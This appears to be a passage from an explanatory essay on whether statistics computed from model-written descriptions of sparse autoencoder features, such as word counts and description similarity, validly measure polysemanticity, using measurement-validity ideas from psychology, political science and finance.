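# Measuring the insides of language models by counting and comparing model-written descriptions: when the numbers are valid

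## How a feature's activations become a description and then a number

A large language model turns text into long vectors of unlabeled numbers at each layer. In automated interpretability, a second language model writes the labels. Researchers show it passages that strongly activate one small part of the first model, and it writes a short phrase, such as "plural nouns", for what that part responds to. Researchers have produced millions of these phrases. Some now compute statistics on them, such as how long they are, how many things they list, and how closely they resemble one another, and treat the results as facts about the first model. These are especially claims about polysemanticity, which means that a single unit responds to several unrelated concepts. Whether these conclusions are sound depends on every step between the model's internal numbers and the final statistic.

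### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own vector of activations at every layer. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one dimension of the intermediate vector in a layer's feed-forward network, and counts it as firing on a token when its activation is positive. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019) has 307,200 neurons.

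Many neurons are polysemantic. The usual explanation, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026) set out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, is superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo the mixing. An SAE is a small network that re-expresses a model's activation vector *x* as a sum of a few learned directions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, each direction *dᵢ* has an activation *fᵢ*, and the two fit together like this:

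fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes both the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty that grows with the size of the activations *fᵢ*. The penalty pushes most activations to exactly zero on any given token. No term in this objective concerns meaning. Researchers hope that sparsity will make each direction match a single human concept, but they have to check this for each feature.

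An SAE's dictionary is the full set of directions it has learned. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature in the largest dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. About 65% of the features in that dictionary never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, so there were no activations to base a description on. The methods for describing neurons and learned directions are much the same, and "feature" can cover both.

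### From activations to a description

Nobody can read passages for 34 million features by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced an automated method that later work followed. They had GPT-4 write a description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then score it. Most of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI counted a little over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about one in three hundred. It also warned that the method was designed to produce short descriptions, while a highly polysemantic neuron may have no short description. This limitation matters for any later measurement that counts the words in a description.

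In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to SAE features and released their software, delphi. Their settings are a good guide to how the pipeline runs.

They first passed ten million tokens of web text through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded which features activated where. Some features drop out at this stage. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% per layer never activated on this sample, and 30% activated no more than 200 times.

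For each remaining feature, they selected 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature was active. A researcher can take the passages with the strongest activations, draw at random from all activating passages, or draw a fixed number from each band of activation strength. The choice affects what the explainer writes.

The passages then went to the explainer, the language model that writes the descriptions, which was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Delimiters marked the activating tokens in each passage, and a list after the passage gave their activation strengths. The prompt contained instructions to write one concise final description, including "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." For one feature, the explainer wrote "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence." At prices then, describing a million features this way would have cost about $200.

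This is still the standard scheme in 2026, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) notes, but the details have become more careful. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer gets up to ten of the strongest passages plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. The test passages come from separate articles, and two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each write descriptions and test the other's. A newer method, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), replaces the single request with a loop in which a language-model agent uses tools to propose, refine and rank hypotheses about a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, calls the fixed sequence of stages "classical" and lists work that extends automated description from single features to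 circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. The newer methods still produce text about a feature, so the question of what a statistic on that text measures remains.

### Accuracy scores

The last stage of the pipeline tests the description. A scorer, usually another language model, receives the description and new passages and predicts how the feature behaves on them. Three versions of this test are common.

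- In simulation, the scorer predicts from the description how strongly the feature activates at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- In detection, the scorer judges for each whole passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

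The simulation score is a Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A description that doesn't help predict the feature's activations scores 0. For detection and fuzzing, many researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating passages the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. Simulation is the oldest of the three methods and takes by far the most compute, but researchers still use it. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to filter features by how well their descriptions predict their activations.

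The three scores can differ widely for the same description. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a description about web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer can easily tell a marked link from a marked non-link, but in simulation it has to find the particular parts of the address where the feature activates. When people rated 81 descriptions against passages, all three scores correlated with their ratings, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

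Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, non-activating passages tend to carry more marks than activating ones. A rule that only counts marks, once given the mark count for the non-activating passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 500 features of GPT-2 small. Language models that read the descriptions had reached 0.838. A score of 0.84 on those tests is therefore weak evidence that a description is good. The descriptions do carry some information, since on ordinary passages without such cues, one scorer achieved a mean correlation of 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them among features. Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, report that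 choices such as the corpus and the draw of passages affect the scores more than the type of SAE does.

### Text metrics

A text metric is a statistic that a researcher can compute from the descriptions alone, without access to the model or its activations. Accuracy scores, such as simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, also require recorded activations to compare with predictions. Four text metrics matter here.

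The simplest number to take from a description is its length in words or tokens. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports a mean of 2.98 words for a public set of labels on 722 SAE features. People wrote those labels, but McCann considers the length typical of automated ones too.

A similar measure is the number of concepts that a description lists. "Mentions of rivers, tax law and the color red" lists three, but that doesn't necessarily mean the feature has three meanings.

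The third requires several descriptions of one feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that sorts a feature's strongly activating passages into five clusters and has an explainer describe each cluster. A separate model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the metric is the mean cosine similarity between them. Low similarity counts as a sign of polysemanticity.

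The fourth number is the count of distinct labels in a whole dictionary. McCann found 235 distinct labels on the 722 features, and 101 of the features had the label "plural nouns".

Papers often report both kinds of number together, and readers can easily mistake evidence that one is valid for evidence that the other is. The PRISM paper also has a description score, which compares a feature's activations on text that fits a description with its activations on control text. On GPT-2 XL, the score for each feature's best description averaged 0.85, and it fell to 0.65 when the researchers reassigned descriptions at random. The drop is decent evidence that the descriptions belong to their features, but it doesn't settle whether the similarity among a feature's five descriptions tracks polysemanticity. McCann also points out that two features with the same label and the same pattern of firing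 must get the same detection score, so even a high score can't rule out that a label fails to tell features apart.

### The chain of inference

When a text metric is the evidence for a claim such as "features in this layer are more polysemantic", the claim depends on a sequence of five steps, and each step needs its own assumption.

| Link | What has to hold |
| --- | --- |
| Property to activations | If the feature has several meanings, inputs of each kind occur in the corpus and activate it |
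| Activations to selected passages | The selected passages represent everything that activates the feature |
| Passages to description | The explainer puts each pattern in the passages into words and adds none of its own |
| Description to statistic | The count or similarity follows the content of the text, whatever its wording |
| Statistic to claim | Differences in the number come from differences in the property and from no other cause |

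Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that activates on mentions of two unrelated things, Socrates and Los Angeles, which makes it polysemantic. It activates on only about 0.01% of all tokens. We can also suppose that nine in ten of its activations are on mentions of Los Angeles and that these are the strongest.

In a corpus of ten million tokens, the feature activates about 1,000 times, about 900 of them on Los Angeles and 100 on Socrates. The first link holds here, but it would have failed in a corpus of computer code. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has roughly a 90% chance of containing neither trigger, so pipelines deliberately select passages where the feature activates.

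If the researcher selects the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly, all ten are about Los Angeles and none are about Socrates. If the researcher instead draws 40 activating passages at random, about four will be about Socrates, and the chance of getting none is only 1.5%.

From the ten strongest passages, the explainer writes "Mentions of Los Angeles". From the wider selection, it might write "Mentions of Los Angeles or Socrates". Or it might follow an instruction against lists and reasonably answer with something the passages share, such as "Names of famous people and places". This step fails with real features too. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines a feature in a GPT-2 dictionary that activates about equally on 232 words with more than one sense, including "foot", "church" and "cell". According to the paper, the feature tracks the form of words, but its automatic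 label reflects surface patterns and misses that function.

The three candidate descriptions of the invented feature have four, six and six words. One of the six-word descriptions names the feature's two triggers exactly, while the other names a broad category in which most members do not activate the feature. Counting listed concepts works better than counting words for the exact description, where it gives the correct number, two. For the broad description, it could give one or two, depending on whether "people and places" is a single item. Two would match the number of triggers, but the items counted would not be the triggers.

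In the last step, a researcher who has only the description "Mentions of Los Angeles" sees that it is short and contains one concept, and wrongly concludes that the feature is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept. The accuracy score does little to reveal the error. In a detection test that samples activating passages in proportion, a perfect scorer with this description accepts the 90% that mention Los Angeles and rejects every non-activating passage, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. A feature that responds only to Los Angeles might instead be described as "Mentions of Los Angeles, including its neighborhoods, sports teams and film studios". This description has twelve words and lists several things, so both the word count and the concept count would rank its feature as the more polysemantic of the two.

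## What polysemanticity is and what it is confused with

The invented feature that activates on Socrates and Los Angeles is easy to classify because nobody would call the two one concept. Whether a real feature counts as polysemantic often depends on the researcher's definition. The usual definition is based on the inputs that activate a feature. A geometric definition is based on the direction of the feature's vector, and work on superposition adds the idea of capacity, the amount of room each concept gets in a model.

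### What activates the feature

Most researchers define polysemanticity by behavior, calling a feature polysemantic if the inputs that activate it fall into unrelated groups. Text metrics are attempts to measure polysemanticity in this sense, since a description summarizes the passages that activate a feature.

Whether a feature counts as polysemantic then depends on which inputs a researcher looks at. Zhang and Wang consider only inputs on which the activation exceeds a cutoff, so a feature that responds strongly to Los Angeles and weakly to Socrates is monosemantic if the cutoff is high and polysemantic if it is low. The corpus also matters. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of BERT, an older language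 model. For one coordinate, three corpora led to three confident but mutually incompatible descriptions.

*NeuronScope* (2026) applies the definition by splitting the text that activates a neuron into short segments, converting them to vectors and clustering them. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the segments form several well-separated clusters. This suggests that the neuron is polysemantic, but separate clusters can still be related. For example, passages about terriers and passages about greyhounds can form two clusters even though both are about dogs.

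Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, started from labeled data instead. For each concept in a dataset, they took the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation, then measured what share of these neurons was common to all the concepts. For four parts of speech, the share was around 38% in Gemma 2 2B and around 18% in an SAE with about 16,000 features.

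They also argue that sharing is too crude a test. A neuron might respond weakly to one news topic and strongly to another, so that its activation level still distinguishes them, and they suggest that such a neuron may count as monosemantic. Their separability score is 0 when a neuron's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. The score is useful to somebody who wants to suppress one topic and leave the others alone, but it departs from the usual meaning of "monosemantic". A feature that always activates at strength 8 on Los Angeles and at strength 2 on Socrates would score 1, even though it responds to two unrelated things and a good description would have to mention both.

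### Comparing directions

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, define polysemanticity without reference to inputs. They assume that each concept has a true direction *vⱼ* in the model's activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. For a dictionary of *m* features with directions *dᵢ*, the measure is

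P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ))

Each feature contributes 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the closest concept's direction, and P is the average of these contributions over the dictionary. A feature that points exactly along one concept has a cosine of 1 and contributes 0. An equal mixture of two orthogonal concepts points along (v₁ + v₂)/√2, so its cosine with each is 1/√2 and it contributes 0.5. An equal mixture of three contributes about 0.67. If one of two concepts has three times the weight of the other, the squared cosine with the heavier one is 9/10, and the feature contributes only 0.1.

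P is exact, but it does not always agree with the behavioral definition. The formula does not require the mixed concepts to be unrelated, so a feature that mixes bread with butter scores the same as one that mixes Socrates with Los Angeles. A direction at right angles to every concept on the list gets the maximum score of 1, although it mixes none of them. It may represent a concept missing from the list, or nothing.

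The formula also gives the same score to a feature that responds to either of two concepts and a feature that responds only when both are present. Suppose *v₁* stands for French and *v₂* for legal text, and a feature points along their equal mixture. An input with one of the two properties has a projection of 0.71 on that direction, and an input with both has 1.41. If the feature activates above 0.5, it responds to anything French and anything legal, which looks polysemantic. If it activates above 1, it responds only to French legal text, which most people would call one specific concept. P is 0.5 in both cases. This matters for the paper's main result, that an SAE with a tight limit on active features can reconstruct activations better by giving concepts that often occur together a joint feature. Mencattini and colleagues count such joint features as polysemantic, including ones that activate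 only when both concepts are present.

### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask how a model divides its dimensions among concepts. (They call the concepts "features".) If *wᵢ* is the vector with which the model represents concept *i*, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A concept's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. Two orthogonal concepts in two dimensions have a capacity of 1 each, for a total of 2. Three unit vectors spread evenly in a plane, at 120 degrees, have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds each, so the total is again 2. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solve, the best allocation is for the most important concepts to get a full dimension each, the least important to get none, and those in between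 to share. Sharing helps only when concepts are mostly absent and occasionally strong.

Polysemanticity is a property of features and capacity is a property of concepts, so one can change without the other. Shi and colleagues give the example of two neurons that each represent one concept. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts and raises P for each neuron from 0 to 0.5. The concepts are still orthogonal, each still has a capacity of 1, and rotating back recovers the original representation. Polysemantic neurons also appear in models that have room to spare, and nobody has measured how much each cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained model. Even a perfect measure of polysemanticity would therefore not establish that a layer is short of room.

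### How many concepts is a court?

We could count one, two or three meanings in a feature that activates on tennis courts and on courts of law. It has one if it tracks the word "court", and two if we count the sports and legal senses separately. A lawyer might count three, separating civil from criminal courts. Somebody determined to find a single concept could propose "places where two sides compete under rules".

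A researcher can distinguish some of these readings by trying sentences about tribunals and tennis that avoid the word "court", and sentences that use it in another sense, such as "to court disaster". A feature for the word will respond only to the second kind. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports evidence that such features may exist. In nine models, neuron activations were more alike for two sentences that shared a word with different meanings than for two that shared a meaning in different words. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the mean similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. In the sparse autoencoders that the paper examined, between 18% and 36% of the features active on such ambiguous words failed to separate the senses. The paper treats these features as monosemantic for a word form. A researcher interested only in meanings would call many of them polysemantic, and more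 data about the features would not settle that disagreement.

Training a larger dictionary doesn't settle it either. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, discuss a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that splits in a larger dictionary into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. They also decomposed the directions of learned features into simpler parts. The parts of a feature for Einstein included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

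Their illustration with colored shapes shows that changing only the list of concepts can reverse the ranking of two dictionaries. The small dictionary has six features, for three colors and three shapes. The large one has nine, for combinations such as "blue square". Suppose that the six color and shape directions are orthogonal and that each combination is an equal mixture of its color and its shape. If the true concepts are the six colors and shapes, P is 0 for the small dictionary and 0.5 for the large one. If the true concepts are the nine combinations, P is 0 for the large dictionary and 0.5 for the small one, because "blue" is only half of the mixture that makes up "blue square".

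Finer features do not necessarily reveal finer concepts in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a counterexample in which the data came from two clusters, but a random dictionary of 1,000 features beat the best two-feature dictionary on the usual training objective over a wide range of sparsity penalties. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective. Zhang and Wang, who call this the granularity problem, define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail.

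A workable definition for judging text metrics is that a feature is polysemantic if the inputs that activate it fall into two or more groups that no single concept covers together. Applying this definition requires specifying the body of text the inputs come from and the level of detail of the concepts.

### What it is confused with

Several other properties can make a description long or miscellaneous. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) has the best collection of examples. Mu and Andreas described each unit of an image classifier with a logical formula over concepts people had marked in the images, searching for the formula whose images best overlapped with those that activated the unit. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic.

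**Breadth.** A broad feature responds to one wide concept. Mu and Andreas describe one unit with a formula that joins "bullring", "pitch", "tennis court", "badminton court" and four more venues with "or", and excludes football fields and railings. They interpret the unit as a detector of sports fields in general, but counting the listed venues would give eight.

Breadth can be much harder to spot than that. Another formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seems to list three unrelated things, but the unit detects vertical rails, for which the image labels had no term. Of the 88 units the researchers judged meaningful, 28 were of this kind. If the 40 polysemantic units all had unrelated-looking formulas too, someone who read only the formulas would take all 68 units for polysemantic and be wrong about 28 of them, or about 41%. An explainer that can write free text might produce "vertical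 rails", but only if it identifies the pattern.

A feature is specific when it responds to one concept only under extra conditions. For example, the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes water that isn't blue, but it contains three terms, one of which names something the feature does not respond to. Ten of the 88 meaningful units had formulas of this type.

**Complexity.** Some features follow a single rule that takes many words to state. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons makes a single comparison, activating mainly when the first sentence contains "man" and the second does not. The neuron's formula also includes "eating" and "dancing", which might be a second meaning or just noise. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), a later paper on such formulas, describes them as among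 the best tools for neurons with several roles, but says they capture those roles only partially.

**Redundancy** means that several features represent one concept. A dictionary in which every feature points along the same concept has a P of 0, so it is perfectly monosemantic but nearly useless. In an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, Zhang and Wang found one feature that activates on definite articles and another that activates on possessives such as "whose". The two rarely activated together, but their output directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding each direction to the model's activations had nearly parallel effects on its output. Descriptions based on the passages that activate each feature would differ and hide this overlap.

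**Uninterpretability.** A feature may have no pattern that people can recognize. Mu and Andreas marked one neuron in the sentence model "unclear", even though its formula overlaps with its activations far better than the "man" neuron's formula does (0.59 against 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match). The unclear neuron's formula combines nouns in the first sentence with the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the second. People also often see patterns in random directions. In the BERT experiment, annotators saw patterns in 80% of the sets of top sentences for real coordinates and in 82% of those for random directions, against 14% for random sets of sentences. A tidy description is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent anything.

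The table shows the pattern each property should produce in the four text metrics, given the definitions and assuming that the explainer accurately describes its input.

| Property | Words | Listed concepts | Similarity among a feature's descriptions | Distinct labels in the dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polysemanticity | Many | Several | Low | No clear effect |
| Breadth | Few if a category name exists, otherwise many | One or many | High for sports fields, low for vertical rails | Fewer if broad labels recur |
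| Specificity | Many | Several, if conditions count | High | More, unless the explainer drops the conditions |
| Complexity | Many | One or several | Low if each description catches part of the rule | More |
| Redundancy | No effect | No effect | No effect | Fewer, unless the contexts differ |
| Uninterpretability | Few if vague, many if invented | Unpredictable | Low, or high if all are vague | Fewer if vague labels recur |

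A long description that lists several things fits four of the six rows. Low similarity is also ambiguous, because hidden breadth, complexity and uninterpretability can all produce it.

### Can anyone validate a measure without knowing the concepts?

All of this assumes a list of concepts, and Mencattini and colleagues accept that nobody has one for a language model. P can't be computed without the true directions, so the most they can do for a substitute measure is check whether it meets conditions that any faithful measure must meet, as they do in an audit of existing metrics. Failing a check counts against a measure, but a measure that passes them all may still track something other than P.

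Zhang and Wang reply that the true concepts are "conditional, not unobtainable". A researcher could infer them from a dictionary if its size is close to the real number of concepts and its features are at a level of detail people can check. I find this less reassuring than it sounds, because they admit that both conditions are hard to confirm for any particular SAE.

A more modest reply is to choose a list and report results relative to it, as Fereidouni and colleagues do. The results then depend on the list. In one Gemma model, four parts of speech shared around 38% of the most active neurons, while the 14 topics of an encyclopedia dataset shared only about 9%. Either figure can support a comparison between the model and an SAE on the same data, but neither is the model's true degree of polysemanticity.

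Researchers can also build cases in which they know the concepts. Scherlis and colleagues grant that what counts as a concept is fuzzy, but argue that in some cases "we know it when we see it". If the inputs are independent random variables that never interact, a neuron that combines them is clearly polysemantic. If a measure fails on such cases, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones, though passing them doesn't guarantee that it will work on a real model.

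The objection also doesn't distinguish between claims that a feature is polysemantic and claims that it is monosemantic. Showing that a feature is polysemantic requires only two groups of activating inputs that no reasonable concept unites, such as Socrates and Los Angeles, and not a complete list of everything else, whereas showing that it is monosemantic requires ruling out every other group, including those that the corpus happens to lack. So the missing list is a serious problem for claims of monosemanticity and for statements such as "12% of the features in this layer are polysemantic", but a smaller one for comparisons that hold the corpus and the level of detail fixed. Comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes often don't hold both fixed, and then the choice of list can determine which dictionary scores better, as it did with the colored shapes.

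## What social scientists require of a measurement made from text

Researchers have no list of the true concepts inside a language model, just as psychologists have no list of how anxious each person truly is. Psychologists faced this problem first, and in the 1950s they worked out what evidence can support a measurement when there is no correct answer to compare it with. Political scientists later adopted their standards, as have some researchers who use language models to measure things.

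### Measuring without a correct answer

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish tests that can be checked against a criterion from tests that can't. Someone who wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can give both to the same pupils and compare the results. A test of "anxiety proneness" has no such criterion. Cronbach and Meehl call anxiety proneness a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test scores. Only a pattern of evidence can support the claim that a test measures a construct.

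In their example, a test called X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X can be used to predict sweating without knowing what it measures, but the correlation alone doesn't show that X measures anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Further results can help decide between these explanations. X correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which should have correlated more strongly with X if it measured ambition.

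These predictions come from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the set of expected relations that ties a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Polysemanticity has only a small network. If a feature responds to unrelated things, readers should be able to sort its activating passages into separate piles, and suppressing the feature should disturb the model's output on more than one subject. A text metric for polysemanticity should rise and fall with such results. If it doesn't, the metric, the theory or the experiment may be wrong. For example, a metric that doesn't rise when a layer has to represent more features may still be valid, because polysemantic neurons also appear in models with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

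People who attach different networks to one word will draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. This can also happen with a polysemanticity metric that gives a high score to a feature active only on French legal text. The score counts in the metric's favor if polysemanticity is defined geometrically and against it if polysemanticity is defined behaviorally.

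Cronbach and Meehl also write that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, word count can be valid only for a particular inference. The word count of a description might be good evidence of how much a reader has to read and poor evidence of how many meanings the feature has.

They doubt that a single coefficient can express construct validity, but they show how to put bounds on it. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. The same reasoning applies to text metrics. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns features to two prompts, one of which asks for more detail. Random assignment makes the prompt independent of polysemanticity, apart from chance imbalances.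 If word count correlates 0.6 with the choice of prompt, about 36% of the variation in word counts comes from the prompt.

### Agreement between different methods

What we can conclude when two measurements of the same thing agree depends on how similar the methods were. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, whereas validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Running one explainer twice on the same passages therefore tests reliability, while comparing its descriptions with how people sort those passages into piles comes much closer to testing validity.

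A score always reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. Campbell and Fiske reanalyze data from the 1930s on the personalities of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Much of what the classmates' ratings had in common must have come from the rating method. A familiar cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person affects the rating of every trait.

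Their remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Convergent evidence is a substantial correlation between different measures of the same trait. Discriminant evidence requires these correlations to be higher than those between different traits, even traits measured by the same method. A well-known test of "social intelligence" failed this requirement. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so the test gave no reason to believe that social intelligence is a separate ability.

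Suppose that the number of concepts in a description correlates 0.5 with people's ratings of how polysemantic the feature is, and also 0.5 with their ratings of how broad it is. These correlations give no reason to prefer polysemanticity to breadth as the explanation. Agreement between two text metrics doesn't help much either. The word count and the concept count of a description could agree just because both depend on the same explainer, prompt and passages.

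### From concept to score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels that lead from an idea to a number. The background concept includes all the meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the one meaning a researcher chooses and defines. An indicator is a procedure for scoring cases, and the scores are its results. For a text metric of polysemanticity, the background concept is polysemanticity in every sense of the word. The systematized concept might be the behavioral definition, applied to a stated body of text at a stated level of detail. The indicator could be counting the concepts in a feature's description, and one feature's score might be 2.

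Adcock and Collier restrict validation to the lower three levels. Critics who ask whether Mexico before 2000 deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy may be objecting to the scoring or to the definition of democracy, and evidence about the scoring can't settle a dispute about the definition. Similarly, evidence about a metric's scores can't settle whether the feature for tennis courts and courts of law has one meaning or two, because the answer depends on how a researcher defines a single meaning. Once the researcher has chosen a definition, validation can test whether the metric gives the right number.

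Researchers must also validate a method again for each new use, as Grimmer and Stewart concluded in a 2013 article on automated analysis of political texts. Jacobs and Wallach brought measurement theory into computer science in a 2021 paper on measurement and fairness. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) use that framework in *Validating LLMs in social science* to list questions for measurements made by language models.

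Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to "validity". They recommend treating the resulting kinds of validity as types of evidence for one overall judgment of validity. Six of these kinds are useful here, along with measurement invariance, which concerns comparisons between groups.

| Evidence | General question | Question for a text metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Do the highest-scoring features look polysemantic to someone who reads their passages? |
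| Content | Does the measure cover every part of the concept? | Does the metric register rare and weakly activating meanings too? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same concept? | Does it agree with people who sort the passages into unrelated groups? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of related concepts? | Does it stay low for broad, specific and complex features with one meaning? |
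| Predictive | Does it correlate with outside outcomes that it should be related to? | Does suppressing a high-scoring feature disturb output on several unrelated subjects? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | If developers choose dictionaries by the metric, do they get better features or just tidier descriptions? |
| Invariance | Does a score mean the same in every group? | Do two listed concepts mean the same in an early layer as in a late one? |

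Invariance has an exact definition. Let *T* be the number of meanings a feature really has, *M* the number the metric gives, and *G* the group the feature belongs to, such as its layer. The metric is invariant if

Pr(M | T, G) = Pr(M | T)

In words, features with the same number of meanings must have the same chances of each score, whichever group they come from. Suppose that 20% of the features in each of two layers have two meanings and the rest have one. The explainer mentions both meanings for 90% of the two-meaning features in the early layer, but for only 50% in the late layer, where the second meaning tends to be rarer. If it never invents a second meaning, 18% of the descriptions in the early layer will list two concepts, against 10% in the late layer. A researcher would report that polysemanticity falls with depth when it is the same in both layers.

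Political scientists sometimes respond to this problem by changing the indicator. Adcock and Collier describe a study of political participation in five countries, in which researchers counted party membership in four countries and work on election campaigns in the United States, where party membership takes a different form. A researcher comparing layers could estimate how often the explainer misses a meaning in each layer and correct for it, but would need some features whose meanings are already known.

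### Negative words in company filings

The best-known failure of a text metric in social science comes from finance. Researchers often measured the tone of company reports by counting negative words from a list in the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary. An outside list appealed to them because they couldn't pick the words to suit their results. But the list came from psychology and sociology, and *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) tested how well it worked on 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed with regulators from 1994 to 2008, about 2.5 billion words.

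By their classification, 73.8% of the words counted as negative using the Harvard list were not negative in a financial context. "Tax" was the most frequent, at 4.8% of the total, followed by "costs" at 4.6%. The list also included "vice", which in these filings mostly appears in the title "vice-president", and "board", as in board of directors.

Loughran and McDonald distinguish two problems with words wrongly counted as negative. A word such as "tax" appears in nearly every filing and mostly adds noise, which weakens the measured relation between tone and other variables. A word such as "mine" or "cancer" is worse, because it indicates a company's industry. In the 1999 filing of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, "mine" made up over a quarter of the negative words. A researcher who used the list could conclude that companies with more negative filings behave differently, when the real difference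 is between mining companies and banks.

They built a replacement by going through every word that occurred in at least 5% of the filings and judging how companies use it. Their list has 2,337 words, about half of which are also on the expanded Harvard list. The two measures correlated 0.70 across filings, but a test against stock returns over the four days from the filing date showed a difference that convergent evidence alone might have missed. A higher share of words from the finance list was associated with lower returns (t = −2.64), while the relation for the Harvard list was too weak to distinguish from chance (t = −1.35).

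The evidence for the new list is less decisive than this contrast suggests. When Loughran and McDonald gave less weight to very common words, the two lists did equally well, with t-values of −3.16 for Harvard and −3.11 for finance. Even with all the control variables, the regressions explained less than 3% of the variation in returns. The negative finance list predicted larger fluctuations in a stock's price over the following year, but so did a list of *positive* words. A correct prediction is weak evidence about what a metric measures if a metric for the opposite property makes the same prediction. The 73.8% figure doesn't depend on these regressions, but it does depend on the researchers' judgment of what counts as negative in finance.

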